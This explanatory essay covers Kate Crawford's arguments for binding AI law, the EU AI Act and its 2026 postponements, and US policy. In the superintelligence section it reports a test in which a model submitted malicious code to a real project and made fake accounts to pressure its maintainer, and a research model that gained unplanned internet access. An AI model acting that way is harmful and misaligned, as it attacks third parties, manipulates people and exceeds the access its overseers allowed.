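# Kate Crawford's views on AI regulation and the EU AI Act

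## Who Kate Crawford is and which laws she comments on

Kate Crawford is a scholar of artificial intelligence and a professor at the University of Southern California. She is best known for *Atlas of AI* (2021), which describes AI as an industry built on data, labour and natural resources, and for concluding from this that governments should bind AI companies by law instead of leaving them to write their own ethics codes. Her comments on regulation mostly concern the European Union and the United States. The EU's 2024 AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others according to risk. The United States, where most of the companies she writes about are based, has no general AI law.

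### Career and advisory roles

Crawford works across computer science, the social sciences and art. She co-founded FATE, a group at Microsoft Research that studies fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI, and in 2017 she and Meredith Whittaker started the AI Now Institute at New York University. AI Now has since published policy reports that she did not work on, so its positions are hers only where she was an author. According to her website, she now leads Knowing Machines, a project in which scientists, artists and legal scholars investigate how companies and researchers train AI systems.

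For the artwork *Anatomy of an AI System*, Crawford and the artist Vladan Joler drew the full life cycle of a single Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker. The Museum of Modern Art in New York later acquired the drawing. Crawford's later book, *Atlas of AI*, extends this approach to the whole industry and has appeared in fourteen languages.

Whether Crawford still works for Microsoft is unclear. On 30 July 2026, the Weizenbaum Institute (2026), a Berlin research centre hosting her for a month's fellowship in August to work on a new book, listed her as a Senior Principal Researcher at Microsoft Research in New York. In November 2026, her own website listed the California professorship and a visiting chair in AI and justice at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, but no Microsoft post. Host institutions often reuse old biographies, so she may have left, but the short biography on her website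 may also simply omit the job. This matters a little because Microsoft is one of the large firms her argument is about, and it employed her for years while she made the case for regulating the industry, which readers can take as a sign of independence or a reason for caution.

She has also advised governments. Her website mentions the United Nations, the White House and the European Parliament, but her best-documented role is on the Spanish government's International Advisory Council on AI. *The President of the Government of Spain receives the new International Artificial…* (2024), a notice from La Moncloa, the prime minister's office, records the council's first meeting in June 2024. The sociologist Manuel Castells presides over the council, whose members include academics and a Google manager. At the meeting, they discussed the public sector's role in AI, political polarisation, and the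 protection of rights and privacy.

The second meeting, in May 2025, was closer to her own subjects. Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation put four items on the agenda: technological sovereignty, algorithmic transparency, European regulation, and AI and competitiveness. Its notice lists Crawford among eleven members. Her seat on the council is evidence that a European government wanted to hear from her, but neither notice records what any member advised.

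### AI as an extractive industry

Crawford considers AI an extractive industry, one that, like mining or oil drilling, takes a raw material and sells what it makes from it. In a 2023 interview with the Green European Journal, she said that AI "has always relied on extracting data, labour, and natural resources at scale", and that chatbots and image generators need more of all three than earlier systems did.

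According to Crawford, a chatbot's answer has a long supply chain that can be traced, even though a user who asks for a draft letter to a landlord gets it in seconds and can't see where it came from.

The chatbot can write such a letter because a company trained the model behind it on an enormous body of text that people wrote for other purposes, much of it scraped from the internet. Crawford also points to the workers who label datasets and moderate content. She says that many systems need thousands of people along the supply chain, and in some cases people even pretend to be the AI. The reply comes from specialised chips in a data centre. Miners extracted the minerals for those chips, factory workers assembled them, and the data centre uses electricity and water each time a user presses enter.

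This is what she means when she says AI is "neither artificial nor intelligent". It is not artificial because it depends on mines, power stations and human work, and not intelligent because, in her view, it is statistical analysis at scale, which is very different from human thought. The claim about intelligence is separate and much more contested now that AI systems prove open mathematical conjectures. Her account of the supply chain does not depend on it, because even an extremely capable system can consume water.

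In the same example, she said one study had estimated that searching through a language model uses five times the energy of an ordinary search, and another that each ChatGPT query is like pouring half a litre of water on the ground. She named neither study, and both figures are second-hand. The half-litre figure in particular should not be treated as a measurement. Crawford attributes the poor numbers to companies guarding their true environmental impact as a corporate secret.

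The word "extractive" also fits some of the inputs better than others. Mining removes ore from the ground, and water that evaporates in a cooling tower is lost to the local supply, at least temporarily, but a web page is still there after a company copies it. Its author may lose control over its use and perhaps a payment. Crawford's complaint about data is therefore more about who benefits than about depletion. Companies harvest whatever people can digitize and use it to train corporate models. She acknowledges that researchers are trying to build models with less data and energy, but in 2023 she thought the field's belief in scale was stronger.

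Her account raises questions for any AI law about where a system's data came from, who did the work and on what terms, and how much power and water it took. The EU's law instead starts mostly with what people use a system for.

### How the EU AI Act works

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT came out, and the European Parliament and the member states adopted it in 2024. It applies directly in every EU country. Its main duties fall on providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on deployers, who use them in their work.

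The Act bans some uses outright. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples, including systems that manipulate people, exploit their vulnerabilities in harmful ways, or score them unfairly in ways that threaten their rights. Two other bans concern topics Crawford has written about. One covers emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, where software claims to infer what people feel from their face, voice or body, unless it serves a medical or safety purpose. The other covers live remote biometric identification by police in public places, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, though the Act allows this in certain serious cases.

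The Act centres on high-risk systems. Most are used in areas that it lists in an annex, including employment, education, law enforcement, migration, essential services and the courts. Examples include software that analyses CVs, evaluates school exams or assesses loan applications (Euronews, 2025). A system is also high-risk if it is a safety component in certain products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its data for bias, keep technical documentation, put the system through a conformity assessment before selling it, and monitor it afterwards.

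A provider whose system falls in a listed area can avoid these duties if it concludes, under certain conditions, that the system poses no significant risk. It must then write the assessment down, enter the system in an EU database and show the assessment to a national authority on request. The provider therefore makes the first judgement on whether the strictest rules apply.

The Act treats general-purpose AI models separately because a large language model has no single use by which to classify it. Every provider of such a model must document it for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training. Providers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological incidents, and loss of human control. The training summary is the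 requirement that relates most directly to Crawford's questions about inputs.

The EU AI Act's transparency rules require chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with a machine, deepfakes to carry a label, and AI-generated content to carry machine-readable marks. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026). Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) puts the maximum fine for banned practices at €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher.

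Several of these layers would apply to the chatbot that drafted the landlord letter. The company behind it must publish a summary of the model's training content, and the chatbot must identify itself as AI. If an employer buys a tool built on the same model to rank job applicants, that tool is normally high-risk, so the heavier duties also apply.

Three types of authority share enforcement. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, most AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises the EU's own institutions. National authorities handle the rest, such as a hiring tool that a small firm builds on another company's model.

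Member states had to designate those national authorities by August 2025, but some were barely set up in the summer of 2026. By then, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had fully notified the Commission of their contact points, and three more countries were close to doing so.

### The timetable after the digital omnibus

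The Act was always due to take effect in stages, and in 2026 the EU moved some of the most important dates. The Commission had proposed the change in November 2025 as part of a "digital omnibus", a package to simplify several digital laws. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the change and appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. According to its preamble, the dates moved because technical standards and national authorities were late, which would have made compliance much more expensive than planned.

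| Date | What applies from then on | Change made by the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act is in force | None |
| 2 February 2025 | Original list of banned uses | None |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models | None |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; AI Office and national authorities can enforce | Providers of older generative systems get four more months to mark their output |
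| 2 December 2026 | Ban on "nudification" and child sexual abuse material; marking duty for older generative systems | New ban |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | None |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties in the listed areas, such as hiring and policing | Moved from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | Moved from 2 August 2027 |

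As of December 2026, companies must follow the Act's rules on banned practices, transparency and newer general-purpose models. Its rules for high-risk systems, which would protect people applying for jobs or loans, do not yet apply.

The delay can also affect products sold after the new deadline. If a provider lawfully puts the first unit of a high-risk system on the market before that deadline, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The Act treats systems meant for public authorities separately. The original law included this grace period too, but the delay gives providers sixteen more months to put qualifying systems on the market.

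The omnibus also loosened some smaller duties. Employers that use AI once had to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff, and now only have to support its development. Other changes made the law stricter. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced the newest ban on 2 December. It covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The AI Office also gained detailed powers over the AI systems it supervises. It can enter business premises, copy records, demand access to a system and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the amendments left the Act's core obligations and philosophy untouched. That is true of the text, but the postponement matters more to people assessed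 by a high-risk system before December 2027.

### The United States

Congress has passed narrow laws that affect AI, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act on non-consensual intimate images, but no general AI law. In September 2026 dozens of AI bills were pending in both chambers, as Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026) counts Colorado, Utah and Texas as states with overarching AI laws, and California has required developers to publish a summary of their training data since January 2026. President Donald Trump has warned states against such laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. The White House prefers agreements with AI companies. On 29 September 2026 it presented an executive order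 together with an industry accord, and the vice president spoke in favour of working with the companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

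## Why Crawford wants binding law and not voluntary ethics

Since at least 2018, Crawford has argued against working with AI companies instead of regulating them, the approach the White House prefers. Her reasoning, spread over several texts and interviews up to 2023, is roughly that a few companies control AI, so the public depends on their goodwill wherever no law applies. In her view, companies tend to abandon that goodwill when it would lose them money or a market, so somebody outside the company needs the power to inspect its systems and, if necessary, stop them.

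### A few companies and their promises

In a 2021 essay for TIME, Crawford described AI as one of the most concentrated industries in the world, driven by a small group of very wealthy people in a handful of cities. In 2023, she told Monya Baker in the podcast *To Solve the AI Problem, Rely on Policy, Not Technology* that fewer than half a dozen companies produced the most powerful models. She said these companies did not reveal how their systems worked and expected the public to trust them. In late 2026, about as few companies make the most powerful models, although anyone can now download Chinese models that are only some months behind.

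Industry concentration matters to Crawford's argument because it makes everyone else depend on what a few firms promise, and she thinks those firms have a poor record of keeping their promises. Concentration alone doesn't show that an industry needs new laws.

Her most detailed evidence concerns Google. *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) recounts how the company's employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to build AI for drone surveillance. Google agreed not to renew the contract, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and technology that contravenes human rights law. Google did not say who would oversee compliance. Journalists then revealed that it was quietly developing a censored search engine for China, which human rights organisations considered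 a clear breach of the new principles. Pichai called the project "exploratory", and Google later dropped it. In February 2025, the company removed the list of excluded applications from its principles, and no outside body had the power to object.

Whittaker and colleagues blame incentives more than bad faith. When Facebook and Twitter announced that they would spend more on security, privacy and fighting misinformation, their share prices fell sharply but briefly. They also cite an experiment in which engineers told to consider a professional code of ethics decided no differently from a control group. One experiment on individuals can't show much about how a company behaves, but it does suggest that a written code changes little on its own.

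The report also warns that "trust us" self-governance may replace or prevent binding regulation. The evidence for this is weaker. The EU proposed its AI Act in 2021, after many companies had published ethics codes, so the codes evidently did not prevent legislation everywhere.

In 2019 Google set up an outside council to advise it on AI ethics and shut it down after little more than a week. Nearly 2,500 employees had signed a petition against one of its members, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* (2019). The philosopher Daniel Susser discussed the episode that month in a Slate article, *Ethics alone can't fix big tech* (2019). He wrote that Crawford thought the fundamental problem with such efforts was their reliance on corporate self-policing, and that she wanted external oversight instead.

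In the *AI Now 2019 Report*, published at the end of 2019, Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues (2019) credit community groups, workers, journalists and researchers, not corporate ethics statements, with achieving limits on AI. The Next Web quotes the passage in *AI Now 2019 report slams government use of facial recognition, biased AI* (2019).

This is good evidence for outside pressure, but not necessarily for law, since employees helped end both Google's part in Project Maven and its ethics council without any new statute. The information scholar Anna Lauren Hoffmann, whom Susser also cites, concluded that people should work to empower such insiders. Crawford supported this too in a report she co-wrote, which recommended seats for ordinary employees on company boards and protection for whistleblowers. The advantage of a legal duty is that it doesn't depend on a leak, whereas Google's staff could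 only petition against projects they had heard of.

### Enchanted determinism

Crawford uses the concept of enchanted determinism, which she developed with the historian of science Alexander Campolo, to answer some people's claim that nobody can regulate AI because even its makers do not fully understand it. In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford (2020) examine how people talk about deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. They find that people describe these systems as magical and beyond present scientific explanation, yet also claim that their predictions are accurate enough to help decide who gets bail or a loan.

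One of their examples is a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University. The researchers took photographs from an American dating site, used a neural network to turn each face into a set of scores, and predicted sexual orientation from the scores. Their model was right 81% of the time for men and 71% for women, while human judges recruited online were right 61% and 54% of the time. Wang and Kosinski found the result hard to explain, but suggested that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive.

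Campolo and Crawford object that an accuracy score has replaced an explanation. Outperforming one group of online workers is weak evidence about what humans can do in general, and has even less bearing on whether anyone should judge sexuality from a photograph. They also think the talk of magic has a political effect, because the makers of such a system get credit for its accuracy but can ask how they could have known when it does harm. This puts AI, in their words, "outside of regulation, outside of responsibility".

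Crawford told Baker that it is difficult to say exactly how a neural network arrives at an answer, but that people do know how companies train these systems and what the algorithms are designed to do. That knowledge is enough for many kinds of regulation. Regulators approve general anaesthetics on evidence of what they do to patients, even though scientists still dispute how the drugs work.

Crawford's concept of enchanted determinism seems to answer the claim that AI can't be regulated, to the extent that regulators can measure what a system does. It explains less convincingly why legislatures have done so little. Crawford wrote in TIME that too many policymakers fall into the trap of enchanted determinism, but she named none. In 2023 she also gave a more ordinary explanation, that vested interests had kept protective laws from passing. The two explanations can be combined. Legal scholars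 Thomasen and Kellen (2025) do something like this in *Smoke & Mirrors*, where they use her concept to describe claims of magic as a strategy for avoiding legal or moral responsibility.

### The remedies she proposes

The remedy Crawford has worked on most directly is the algorithmic impact assessment. For example, before a welfare office signs a contract for software that picks out claims for fraud checks, it tests how the software performs and asks the people who would be subject to it whether they want it used at all. Crawford told Baker that Canada and Australia already use such assessments.

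Public purchasing is a clever place to begin because a government can set conditions as a customer even without a general AI law. But those conditions do not apply to a private employer that buys a hiring tool, and they achieve little if officials can read a damning assessment and buy the system anyway.

Testing requires access, which vendors often refuse by claiming trade secrecy. Whittaker and colleagues wanted companies that sell AI to governments to waive any trade secrecy claim that would prevent a full audit, and wanted public buyers to insist on this before signing a contract. Five years later, Crawford described a milder arrangement for high-stakes uses, in which the company would keep its source code private but let outsiders test the system under controlled conditions, so that people could at least learn its error rates. A legislature would probably find this easier to pass, but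 inspectors would learn less from it, since the reasons a system fails certain people may not be clear from its error rates.

Crawford argued in TIME that countries should require rigorous tests of AI that directly affects people's lives, as many already do for medicines and vaccines. She cited a review in the British Medical Journal of 232 algorithms for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting how patients would fare, which found that none was fit for clinical use. In 2023 she added aircraft to the comparison. She also conceded that drug approval sometimes fails, as it did in the United States with the opioid painkiller OxyContin, but thought that a flawed process was much better than none.

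The comparison with drug trials works well for the COVID-19 algorithms, which had a defined purpose and a measurable result, but less well for a chatbot. A drug trial tests a treatment for a particular condition, whereas people use the same chatbot to write letters, ask about symptoms and produce code, and its maker may change it every few months. When Baker asked whether regulators should examine the technology or its applications, Crawford said they need to test the system itself and then study it in the hospital, classroom or courtroom where people use it.

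Crawford would refuse some systems outright, without testing them first. She calls this a "politics of refusal" and thinks societies lost the habit during decades of enthusiasm for anything new. Whittaker and colleagues applied the idea to facial recognition, which they said communities should have the right to reject in public and private settings. The EU AI Act's list of banned practices gives refusal a legal form, though legislators decide what to ban, not the affected communities.

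Crawford began to change her mind about who should enforce these rules. The 2018 report recommended giving existing agencies more power to regulate AI in their own fields, because health, education, welfare and criminal justice each have their own history and hazards. It predicted that a national AI safety body would struggle to match the agencies' expertise. In 2023 Crawford said that she had sometimes been "on the fence" about whether existing agencies would be enough. But because of the pace of the previous year, in which ChatGPT and then GPT-4 came out, she was "starting to come around to the belief" that the United States might need a dedicated agency that employed social scientists as well as engineers.

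That is a cautious endorsement, and the older worry about expertise still applies, because a body that can analyze a language model may know very little about how a welfare office works. Since she wants scrutiny of both the technology and its uses, it would be consistent for her to support a dedicated agency alongside the existing ones, although she did not describe how they would divide the work.

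### Whether law can do without ethics

Susser agrees with Crawford that AI needs new laws and external oversight, and disagrees with her mainly about how much to expect from ethics. In his view, ethics can supply a blueprint for good technology but can't build it. Ethics boards and company principles should raise awareness and act as a conscience for the industry. Susser also thinks law has the same weaknesses as ethics. Lobbyists can strip a bill of its most important provisions, and legislators are slow. In 2019, most American federal privacy law was older than the internet.

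His point about the blueprint is hard to avoid. Some courts use software that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime if released before trial. A law might require this software to be fair, but Whittaker and colleagues themselves explain that fairness has several mathematical definitions. One requires that people with the same risk score reoffend at the same rate, whatever their race. Another requires the software to make wrong predictions equally often for each race. Except in very constrained cases, no system can satisfy both. Somebody has to decide which kind of unfairness is worse, and that is an ethical decision even when a parliament makes it.

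Crawford can accept this, and the 2018 report largely does, so the disagreement with Susser is fairly small. The report grants that ethics codes provide a shared language, educate people and set standards by which others can later judge a company. It objects that corporate codes tend to leave ethical questions to a narrow circle of experts, and to cover how to build a system better but not whether to build it.

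The more serious problem with binding law is that it is slow. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, considers legislation indispensable but also wants companies to govern themselves, because their own rules can adapt faster even if they have less force, according to Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules to December 2027 supports this complaint. But a company can change its own rules just as fast when they become inconvenient, as Google did, which favors Crawford's position. To delay its rules, the EU had to amend a published regulation, and the new dates are also binding.

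Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026) argues that companies enforce their own rules when it suits them and that governments regulate when it is politically expedient. It proposes an independent layer of accountability that serves the public interest. Crawford's impact assessments, which include consulting affected people, partly serve this purpose. But an independent body that can't compel a company to open its systems has the same problem as an ethics board, and that power normally comes from a state.

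### Whether heavy rules protect the largest firms

Compliance costs money, and a large company can spread the cost over more customers than a small one can. A law meant to restrain the biggest AI companies might therefore protect them from competition. This would be an awkward result for Crawford, whose first premise is concentration.

LAION, a German non-profit that supports open AI research, made a version of this argument in an April 2023 open letter to members of the European Parliament. According to Silke Hahn, in *Top researchers on the AI Act* (2023), the letter's supporters included prominent AI researchers and an association of about 400 German companies. They accepted regulation in principle but feared that uniform rules for general-purpose AI would hold back open-source research and leave Europe dependent on a few American providers, perhaps past a "point of no return".

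Hahn's account of the letter contains no estimate of compliance costs, but it does include one for computing power. LAION's co-founder Christoph Schuhmann put the price of a supercomputer with 25,000 specialised chips, the estimated scale of GPT-4's training, at around €2 billion. At that price, only a few organisations could compete even without an AI law, which is presumably why the letter also called for large public computing facilities. None of Crawford's remedies would provide such facilities. They would make the industry more accountable, but it could stay just as concentrated.

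The final EU AI Act met some of LAION's concerns by exempting most open-source general-purpose models, though not the most advanced ones, from the duty to supply technical documentation. Maarten Herbosch, a legal scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium, argues in *Beyond the False Dichotomy* (2026) that regulators don't have to choose between safety and innovation. He compares the EU AI Act with an American proposal to suspend state AI laws and concludes that both undermine their own aims. He recommends narrow procedural duties, such as good documentation and clear accountability, which build on existing law and should place little burden on innovators.

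That helps some of Crawford's proposals more than others. Documentation and access for testers could be fairly cheap, and a legislature could limit them to high-stakes uses. Approval modeled on that of medicines could be a heavier burden, because clinical trials are slow and expensive. If regulators applied that model to every AI product, LAION's fear would be reasonable. Crawford did single out systems that directly affect people's lives, which limits the burden, but small firms also make such systems, including hiring and medical software.

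### Whether superintelligence is a distraction

In 2023 Crawford told Baker that the attention to artificial general intelligence (AGI) was "an enormous distraction" from how AI systems actually work, their errors and the social harms they could cause. AGI usually means a system that can match humans across the full range of mental tasks. Her view predates ChatGPT. She and Whittaker had already argued on the podcast Recode Decode that people should worry less about killer robots and more about how hiring software handles résumés, as GotchaMobi's *Artificial intelligence is already here. How will it change your life?* recounts.

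In the abstract for *Who's Afraid of AI?*, a talk apparently from late 2023 that was later cancelled, Crawford wrote that the people raising the loudest alarm about existential risk were also the people building the technology. She argued that the alarm brought them investment and political power while AI's lasting harm to the environment, people and institutions went unnoticed.

The word "distraction" is harder to defend in 2026. AI systems now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a July test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and says no harm resulted. In September OpenAI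 paused the training of its most capable models for eleven days after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

Neither incident fits easily among the harms of language models that Crawford listed in 2023, such as mistakes, disinformation, defamation and breaches of privacy. The incidents don't prove that AI will overthrow humanity, the scenario she dismissed, but a regulator who looked only for the harms she listed would have had no reason to test whether a model attacks other people's software. A statistical model that can carry out an attack needs the same precautions as an intelligent one, so Crawford's view that AI is statistics and not intelligence makes no difference here.

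Her theory about the alarmists is partly right. It fits Amodei, who both builds frontier models and warns of existential risk, but it doesn't fit others. LAION's Schuhmann told Hahn that the physicist Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, had pressed the EU to treat general-purpose AI as high-risk. Schuhmann disliked the idea, but if his account is accurate, worry about existential risk led to a demand for stricter law. *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* (Rao, 2026) reports that in October 2026 one of the researchers known as the "godfathers of AI" wrote that societies should approach AI as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. Crawford had made the same comparison three years earlier.

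Her case for binding law does not depend on AGI being a distraction. It rests on who controls AI and whether they keep their promises, and these concerns are more pressing if the systems are more dangerous than she thought. OpenAI's pause, for example, may well have been responsible, but OpenAI chose when to stop and when to restart. The testing she proposed could also cover frontier models, since she wanted regulators to examine the technology as well as its uses, and she expected lists of AI harms to grow.

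The claim matters more for priorities, because legislators have limited time and Crawford fears they will spend it on hypothetical machines while software rejects real job applicants. The EU's stated reason for postponing the high-risk duties in the omnibus was that standards and authorities were late. The delay therefore doesn't clearly confirm her fear, even though the duties for general-purpose models were not postponed. More attention to present harms would not have been enough without people to write the standards and staff the authorities.

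## What Crawford has said about the EU AI Act and US policy

Crawford has commented on particular laws much less often than on the AI industry. Nearly all her known remarks about the EU AI Act date from 2021 to 2023, when it was still a draft, and most are a sentence or two in an essay or interview about something else. Some of her complaints still apply to the final law and others don't, and she misdescribed the draft in a couple of places.

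### Emotion recognition

Crawford called for regulation of emotion recognition in *Time to regulate AI that interprets human emotions*, an article published in Nature on 6 April 2021, two weeks before the Commission published its draft Act. She described 4 Little Trees, a Hong Kong program whose makers claim it assesses children's emotions while they do classwork. It maps a pupil's face, picks a category such as happiness or fear, gauges motivation and forecasts grades. Companies were selling similar tools to monitor employees who worked from home during the pandemic.

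Her main evidence was a 2019 review in which the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other scientists examined research on facial expressions. They found that people do not reliably show an emotion through the same facial movements, and that one movement can accompany several emotions, as when someone scowls while concentrating. Researchers also knew too little about the effects of culture and context.

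Many of the tools sort faces into the six emotions that the psychologist Paul Ekman proposed after fieldwork in Papua New Guinea in the 1960s. Crawford argues that engineers adopted Ekman's theory because six fixed categories suited what their software could do. Ekman still believes that faces convey universal emotions, but Crawford reports that he has seen no evidence that the automated tools work.

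Her claims about the science have become stronger over time. In Nature she wrote of "deep scientific disagreement", but in 2023 she told Baker that there was "literally no scientific evidence" that anyone could read a person's feelings from a facial expression. The review supports the earlier wording better, because Barrett's group found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, though not reliably enough to judge an individual.

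Crawford wanted legislation against unproven uses of emotion recognition in education, health care, employment and criminal justice, and she wanted the technology to get the kind of scientific scrutiny that medicines get. The EU's draft did much less than this, listing emotion detection by police and border authorities as high-risk and requiring anyone using emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it.

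The final Act bans the use of AI to infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble lists three shortcomings of such systems: limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett's group had named the same three in its review, which seems to have reached the people who wrote the law. There is no good evidence that Crawford influenced the ban. She has advised the European Parliament, but the Weizenbaum Institute's biography of her gives no subject or date for that work. The EU's data protection authorities called for a near-total ban on inferring emotions in June 2021, and the Parliament put a ban into its negotiating position two years later.

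The ban also covers only some of the uses that worried Crawford. In TIME, she listed job interviews, classrooms, airport security and law enforcement. The ban applies to classrooms, and to job interviews because the Commission interprets "workplace" to include recruitment. Police and border guards can still use emotion recognition, although the Parliament had wanted to stop them, and the high-risk duties for their systems start only in December 2027. The ban also doesn't cover software that infers an employee's mood from the wording of emails, because the Commission limits the ban to systems that use biometric data such as faces and voices.

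In Nature, Crawford compared emotion recognition to the polygraph, which American authorities used for decades despite inconsistent results. She wrote that federal law eventually prohibited most uses, but the 1988 law restricts private employers and exempts government agencies, which still use polygraphs. The EU's rules on emotion recognition similarly protect employees but leave police free to use the technology.

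The EU went further than she had asked in one respect. Under her article's proposal, a company could have sold such a tool once it had proved that it worked. The workplace ban applies however accurate the software is, partly because, according to the preamble, employees and students have much less power than the people who would be monitoring them.

### Live and later facial recognition

Crawford made her most specific criticism of the draft Act in TIME in August 2021. She wrote that the draft would ban most "real-time" biometric identification but failed to define "real-time". She added that a camera network running facial recognition live would be illegal, while a system that analysed footage after a political protest "would be fine".

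Crawford's complaint about the definition of a real-time system is wrong as she put it. Article 3 of the draft defined such a system as one that captures, compares and identifies "without a significant delay", and it included short delays so that nobody could avoid the ban by waiting a moment. But the draft did not say how long a delay had to be to count as significant, so it was unclear whether the definition covered a police force that runs its footage through the software every half hour. The final Act keeps almost the same definition and still sets no limit, so the narrower complaint that the definition is imprecise remains valid.

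She also made the ban sound broader than it was. It applied only to law enforcement in publicly accessible places, with exceptions for finding victims, preventing imminent threats and tracing suspects in crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021), the legal analysis she relied on, noted that European companies could still sell live systems to governments abroad. Private uses, such as a shop scanning its customers, remained under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Unless national law specifically allows the scanning, the GDPR requires consent from each person scanned, which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius considered practically impossible to obtain.

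Crawford was closer to the truth about later analysis of footage. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius did say that the ban didn't cover it, but they also noted that such systems would count as high-risk, which meant, among other things, keeping logs and having two people check each match. Calling it "fine" was therefore too strong, though under the draft only live identification needed a judge or independent authority to approve each use.

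The Parliament voted in June 2023 to ban live identification in public places completely. France, which wanted to use AI against crime and terrorism, lobbied hard to soften the Parliament's measures, according to the Green European Journal. The final Act kept the exceptions but tightened them. Police can now use live identification only if national law permits it and a court or independent authority approves, and they can look for suspects only in listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

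The final Act added limits, absent from the draft, on identifying people later from recordings. Suppose police have footage of a demonstration at which someone smashed a shop window. They can use facial recognition to identify that person without asking a judge, because the Act exempts the first identification of a suspect when it is based on verifiable facts linked to the crime. If they then want to search other recordings for the suspect, they must request authorisation within 48 hours. They may not run the whole crowd through the software just to see who attended.

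As written, these limits answer most of Crawford's objection, but they are among the high-risk duties that have been postponed. Until they apply, police who identify protesters from recordings are subject to the EU's 2016 directive on police data and to national law, and the AI Act adds little.

### Praise for the draft and the AI bill of rights

Two months after the TIME essay, Crawford was more positive. In *Q&A with Microsoft Research's Kate Crawford on Her New Book*, an October 2021 interview with Metter for her employer's blog, she said the EU had made "substantive progress" towards a general framework for AI and that the United States urgently needed to catch up. This is compatible with the essay, since a draft can be a good start and still have gaps.

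In the same interview, she mentioned that Eric Lander and Alondra Nelson, of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, were calling for a bill of rights for AI. She expressed mild support, calling this "interesting to see", but did not say which rights the bill should contain or who should enforce them.

The office published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022. It set out five principles, including protection from algorithmic discrimination and the option of dealing with a human instead of a machine. Although a government had written it, it was not binding, so it had the same weakness as the corporate ethics codes that Crawford had criticised.

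Some of its ideas became duties for federal agencies. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and a budget office memo the following March required agencies to assess systems that could affect people's rights or safety. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back as president in January 2025. His administration replaced the memo that April but still told agencies to test "high-impact" AI and write an impact assessment before using it. Impact assessments, Crawford's favourite remedy, have thus outlasted the bill of rights, at least inside the federal government. But the requirement rests on a memo that any president can withdraw, and it doesn't bind private companies.

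### The complaint that the law is too narrow

At a Fordham University event on 11 November 2021, Crawford argued that policy should consider the exploitation of labour, data and natural resources in making AI. In *The Literal – and Figurative – Atlas of Artificial Intelligence*, DeGregorio (2021) presents this as a criticism of the draft AI Act and the GDPR, and describes both as concerned mainly with data protection. That description fits the GDPR much better than the Act, which takes most of its mechanisms from product safety law. Crawford's quoted words are more general. She wanted "a wider set of parameters" than the technical capabilities of AI systems, and hoped that regulation would include them within a decade.

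The final Act protects people who are subject to AI at work, but not the people whose work goes into AI. A provider of a high-risk system must document how workers labelled its training data. It doesn't have to record what it paid them, or whether they spent the day looking at violent images. The Act includes some duties on data and energy, but has no rules on mining.

An AI law may not be the right place for these subjects. A miner who digs cobalt for a data centre needs the same protection as one who digs it for a car battery, and a law that covered only the first would be odd. The EU has broader laws on supply chains. Since 2021, importers of tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold have had to check whether their purchases finance armed conflict. A 2024 directive requires large companies to look for labour abuses and environmental damage among their suppliers.

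These laws weaken Crawford's complaint about the Act but don't fully address her concern. The minerals regulation leaves out cobalt and lithium, which she named to Baker, and the EU has since narrowed the supply-chain directive and postponed its start. In 2021 she wanted policy that considered the whole of AI production, but the EU still regulates that production through separate laws that different authorities enforce.

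### Testing, auditing and "regulation debt"

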